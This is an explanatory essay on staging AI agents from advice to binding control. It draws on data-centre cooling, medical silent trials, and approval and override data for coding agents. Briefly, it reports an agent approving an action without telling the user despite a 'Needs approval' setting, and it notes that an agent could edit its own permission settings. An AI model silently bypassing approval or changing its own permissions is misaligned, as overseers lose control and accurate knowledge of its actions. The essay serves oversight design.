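Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators had been checking each recommendation and carrying it out themselves, and found that this took too much effort and supervision. The operators had learned from the system, for instance that spreading the cooling load over more machines saves energy, but they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual steps. The published reason for making the advice binding was therefore workload. Gamble and Gao don't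 report how often operators had rejected a recommendation, or whether they had been right to.

By August 2018, the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it took a snapshot of the sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions, and chose the ones with the lowest energy use that satisfied the safety limits. It had eight safeguards:

- It estimated its own uncertainty and discarded actions with low confidence.
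- It checked each action against the operators' safety limits, and the local control system checked it again.
- It monitored the plant continuously for violations.
- It switched automatically to a neutral state after a violation.
- It made that transfer smoothly, to avoid sudden changes.
- The cloud system and the physical plant stayed in constant communication.
- Conventional rules stood ready as a backup.
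- Operators could override the system at any time.

Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. SafeOpt similarly widens its set of safe settings, but it has a stated test for each new setting, while Gamble and Gao give no test for widening Google's range.

When the system launched, efficiency was 12% better than before AI control. Nine months later it was about 30% better, and the training data had grown from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the additional data. However, they compared the results with a historical baseline, not with similar data centres under the old rules, so changes in weather, computing load or equipment could account for part of it. The 30% also can't be compared with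 the 40% from 2016, because the two figures use different measures and baselines.

Google's data-centre controller may not have used reinforcement learning. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, counts BCOOLER as a case but does not count Google's data centres unless a public primary source establishes that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than prediction alone. This matters because a controller that only predicts may never explore. Gamble and Gao describe a system that avoids low-confidence actions, and they mention no deliberate trials.

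An agent can also start safely without an advisory stage, by acting within limits from the beginning. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate Google system that learned to regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor after a few hours of exploration, with little prior knowledge. University of Waterloo course slides of the same title explain how the exploration stayed safe. The agent varied its controls at random within a preset range, and a cap limited the change from one 30-second step to the next.

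### How closely the stages resemble safe exploration

The move from advice to control has four common stages, and each resembles one of the six routes to safe exploration proposed in 2016.

| Stage | What happens to the agent's choice | Closest route | Where the resemblance ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | The system records it and does nothing else | Simulated exploration | The tickets are real, but nobody sees what the choice would have caused |
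| Advisory | A person decides whether to follow it | Human oversight | The person has to review every choice, not only the risky ones |
| Binding with override | It takes effect unless someone or something stops it | Trusted policy oversight | The override helps only if it comes before the harm is final |
| Binding | It takes effect | Bounded exploration | The resemblance holds only if enforced limits keep the worst choice tolerable |

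An advisory stage also produces demonstrations the agent can learn from, whenever staff reject a recommendation and do something else. A risk-sensitive criterion changes what the agent tries to achieve, not who approves its actions, so it doesn't correspond to any of the stages.

The resemblance is closest when the agent acts on real tickets and a trusted system can still take over. It is weakest in the shadow stage, which is better understood as a test before exploration begins. The agent's choices never take effect in that stage, so it isn't exploring, and often it isn't learning either, because testers usually want the system to stay the same during the test.

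Algorithms for safe exploration also give the agent more freedom only when evidence supports it. Conservative UCB, for example, checks its quality reserve before every trial. A timetable with four weeks of advice followed by direct control also extends freedom in stages, but it gives the agent control regardless of what happens during those weeks.

### What silent trials can and can't find

In medicine, a shadow stage is called a silent trial. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such trials in pathology, defines one as running a frozen AI system on live clinical data while keeping its predictions invisible to clinicians. A silent trial can reveal problems that can't be seen in old records, such as predictions that arrive too late to use. It can also test the system in the hospital where it would be used. A researcher quoted in the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines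 for safer AI use in medicine* warns that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap in knowledge.

*STEP* cites *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, which found 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries. The review notes that silent evaluation has received less attention than developing algorithms on existing data or running formal clinical evaluations.

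Since the AI's prediction never affects the patient, researchers have to compare it with something that happened anyway. *The silent trial* reports on a tool that looked for blocked kidneys in ultrasound images. The researchers counted a kidney as blocked if the patient had surgery, and they acknowledge that the decision to operate depends on patients' preferences and surgeons' judgement. If the tool correctly found a blockage and the surgeon decided to wait, the trial would record a false alarm. A ticket agent has the same problem if the company grades it by how often it agrees with staff, because every case where the agent was right and the staff were wrong counts against it. To avoid this, people have to grade the cheap model's unsent answers on their merits.

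When people do see the AI's answer, it also matters whether they see it before or after deciding. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a trial with five nurses and five junior doctors who assessed patients before surgery in Singapore. They had to finalise each decision before asking the chatbot, so it couldn't influence the decisions it was compared with. They then noted whether its recommendation agreed with the one they had reached with a senior physician.

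Medicine offers much less evidence on the step from advice to action. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 8,532 registered trials by how autonomously the AI worked and found almost no prospective evaluations of semi-autonomous systems.

### Advice that people follow selectively

An advisory stage produces real outcomes because the advice affects what customers receive. But staff choose which recommendations to follow, and this can make the cheap model look better than it is, just as a router's own choices can. For example, if the agent recommends the cheap model for every ticket and staff accept mostly when the ticket looks easy, the cheap model's results will come mostly from tickets that look easy.

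| Type of ticket | Share of all tickets | How often staff accept the advice | Share the cheap model resolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 90% | 85% |
| Hard | 40% | 20% | 50% |

When staff followed the advice, the cheap model resolved 80% of tickets, the same as the strong model's average. If the company makes the advice binding, the cheap model gets every ticket and its rate falls to 71%. The 80% figure was accurate, but it reflected both the agent's advice and the staff's choices about when to follow it.

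Separating the results for easy and hard tickets would correct the error in this example. In practice, though, staff may also react to things the company doesn't record, such as an angry tone or a half-remembered earlier complaint. The safest remedy is again to have staff follow the recommendation on a small, randomly chosen share of tickets, except where the recommended action is dangerous. Those customers may get worse answers, but even an advisory stage needs some exploration if the company is to predict from its results what binding advice would do.

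### Advice that nobody checks

People may also ignore advice, as Google's operators might eventually have done if following it had remained so laborious. The advisory stage then costs money and produces few results. The opposite problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without examining it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) tested whether people reviewing commands would reject a dangerous one. Claude Code asked 1,053 paid testers to approve a series of commands, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

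At these rates, human approval would do little to protect the ticket company. If the cheap model tried to wipe 100 accounts, reviewers like these would let it wipe 86, or 95 once they were used to clicking to approve. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may take more care with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. But neither explains why the testers caught fewer commands as the session went on.

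Data from ordinary use suggest the same thing. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for permission. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different tasks.

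Binding choices with a good automatic check can therefore be safer than advice with an inattentive reviewer. The figures on plans also suggest that people's attention is better spent reviewing plans than individual actions, although users may reject plans for taste as well as safety. For example, a manager could review one proposal a week, such as sending all password resets to the cheap model, instead of approving thousands of tickets one at a time.

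*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly concludes that if approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its official level indicates. It suggests measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends testing whether reviewers notice errors by planting incorrect proposals that the system will block before they take effect.

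The official level can also be inaccurate for technical reasons. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With the setting "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes let an automatic reviewer approve an action without telling the user. The documented example, creating an email draft, was harmless, but a user who relied on the setting would have believed that nothing could happen without their consent.

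### Autonomy that grows with trust

Users often extend an agent's authority without testing it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users of Claude Code let it work without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to 9%. Experienced users may have switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the work as it happened, which can be sensible. They may also have moved on to harder tasks or benefited from a better product, so the figures can't show whether their trust was justified.

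*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that makes this kind of promotion automatic. In a test with simulated users, the agent sent fewer approval requests to a user who had approved 95% of past ones, and it stopped asking about low-risk plans. It still asked about sensitive files, regardless of the user's record. But the average Claude Code user approves 97% of requests, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous ones too. A high approval rate can mean that the agent is good or that users aren't reading the requests, and a rule based on that rate would promote the agent in both cases.

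### What changes when the agent acts

Having a person carry out each recommendation also slows the agent down. Google's direct controller made a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. At 10,000 tickets a day, the ticket agent would make one about every nine seconds. If nobody responds to a fault for an hour, it can affect more than 400 tickets, compared with about 20 if the agent only advises on 5% of them.

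Acting at scale can also create situations that never occur while people decide. Rawat demonstrates this with a simulated shop that chooses among six discounts for each customer. Customers come to expect the discounts the shop has offered before, so charging full price earns the most in the long run. Rawat ranked six pricing policies using records of the shop picking discounts at random. With one standard method, the ranking was almost uncorrelated with the policies' true value (−0.04). The full-price policy would have lowered the discounts customers expected to a level that the records hardly contained. When the records came from seven different past policies, the correlation rose to 0.70.

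The ticket agent's advisory records come from a queue in which staff make the decisions. Customers who often get a poor first answer may start to write longer messages, ask for a person, or open two tickets at once, and the records can't show how the agent would handle these changes. Rawat concludes that guardrails and staged live trials are still necessary.

When every choice becomes binding, the company also loses its comparison group. Google had one in 2016, when it could switch the recommendations off, but it published no such comparison for the later system. The ticket company can keep a comparison group by always sending a random 5% of tickets to the strong model, at a cost of $125 a day in lost savings. Billing disputes are rarer, so a larger share of them should be set aside for comparison.

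A binding floor has a similar drawback. Once the system blocks the cheap model from billing disputes, it gets no new results on how the model handles them, so a later version that could handle disputes would stay blocked. Running each new version on a sample of disputes in a shadow stage would provide the missing evidence.

Some deliberate variation after promotion is worth a small loss in performance. Rawat describes how Meta collected data to improve the program that bids for its advertisers. For two weeks, on a fraction of its traffic, Meta randomly varied its trusted program's bids by about 5%. This reduced performance by about half a percent, and the platform would hardly have accepted larger variations.

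### Conditions for promotion

It makes sense to promote one type of action at a time. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents for scientific computing with three levels of autonomy: assist, approve and autopilot. The agents work at the approve level. They may edit files in the user's project without asking, but they need permission to submit a job or write anywhere else. One reason is that an agent with wider access could change its own permission settings. No type of action has yet reached autopilot, which is acceptable if the evidence doesn't support promoting one. The ticket company could likewise let the agent choose models for password resets but still only advise on refunds.

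Before it makes the agent's choices binding for a class of tickets, the company should be able to show four things:

1. The floor already blocks choices for that class, and the agent can't edit the floor or the records behind it. Irreversible actions, such as deleting an account, need a separate block.
2. On tickets assigned at random, the cheap model's success rate is at most three points below the strong model's, with 95% confidence. Agreement with staff and approval rates don't count.
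3. If the company is relying on reviewers to catch mistakes, they have caught planted ones. A team that catches 14 out of 14 has shown with 95% confidence that it catches more than 80%.
4. The way back has worked in a rehearsal. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests measuring how soon someone responds, how long they take to gain competent control, what information they receive, and what the agent does in the meantime.

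Removing the override requires more evidence. If staff rarely use it, either the agent rarely needs correcting or staff have stopped checking. The company can find out which by planting mistakes and seeing whether staff catch them. It should also grade the answers that staff overrode. If their interventions usually improved the result, the override is still useful.

### Conditions for return

Returning to an earlier stage should require less evidence than promotion, because an unnecessary return costs only money. The ticket company could write its conditions as follows.

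| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One irreversible failure | Stop that type of action everywhere at once |
| A sequential test shows that a class has fallen below its floor | Send the class to the strong model |
| The provider updates the model, or the tickets change noticeably | Return to the shadow stage and collect new evidence |
| Grades stop arriving, or the comparison group disappears | Use the strong model until measurement resumes |

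Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking the user for approval if its automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Applying this trigger takes no judgement, but control then passes to users, who missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own test, even early in a session.

Returning to advice is also impractical for the ticket company, because its staff couldn't review 10,000 tickets a day. The company should instead return to its default option, the strong model, and let the agent make recommendations in the background. Google's system likewise fell back on conventional rules that could run the plant without it. This switch should be automatic, but a person should have to approve the next promotion, as when Trane switched BCOOLER back on by hand.

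Finally, each stage needs a review date, or the floor may remain a warning for years, as has happened with many email domains. If the evidence is still incomplete on that date, the floor should start to block choices unless a named manager records a reason for the delay, since keeping a ticket away from the cheap model costs only 25 cents. The agent's recommendations, however, should stay advisory until the evidence is complete.
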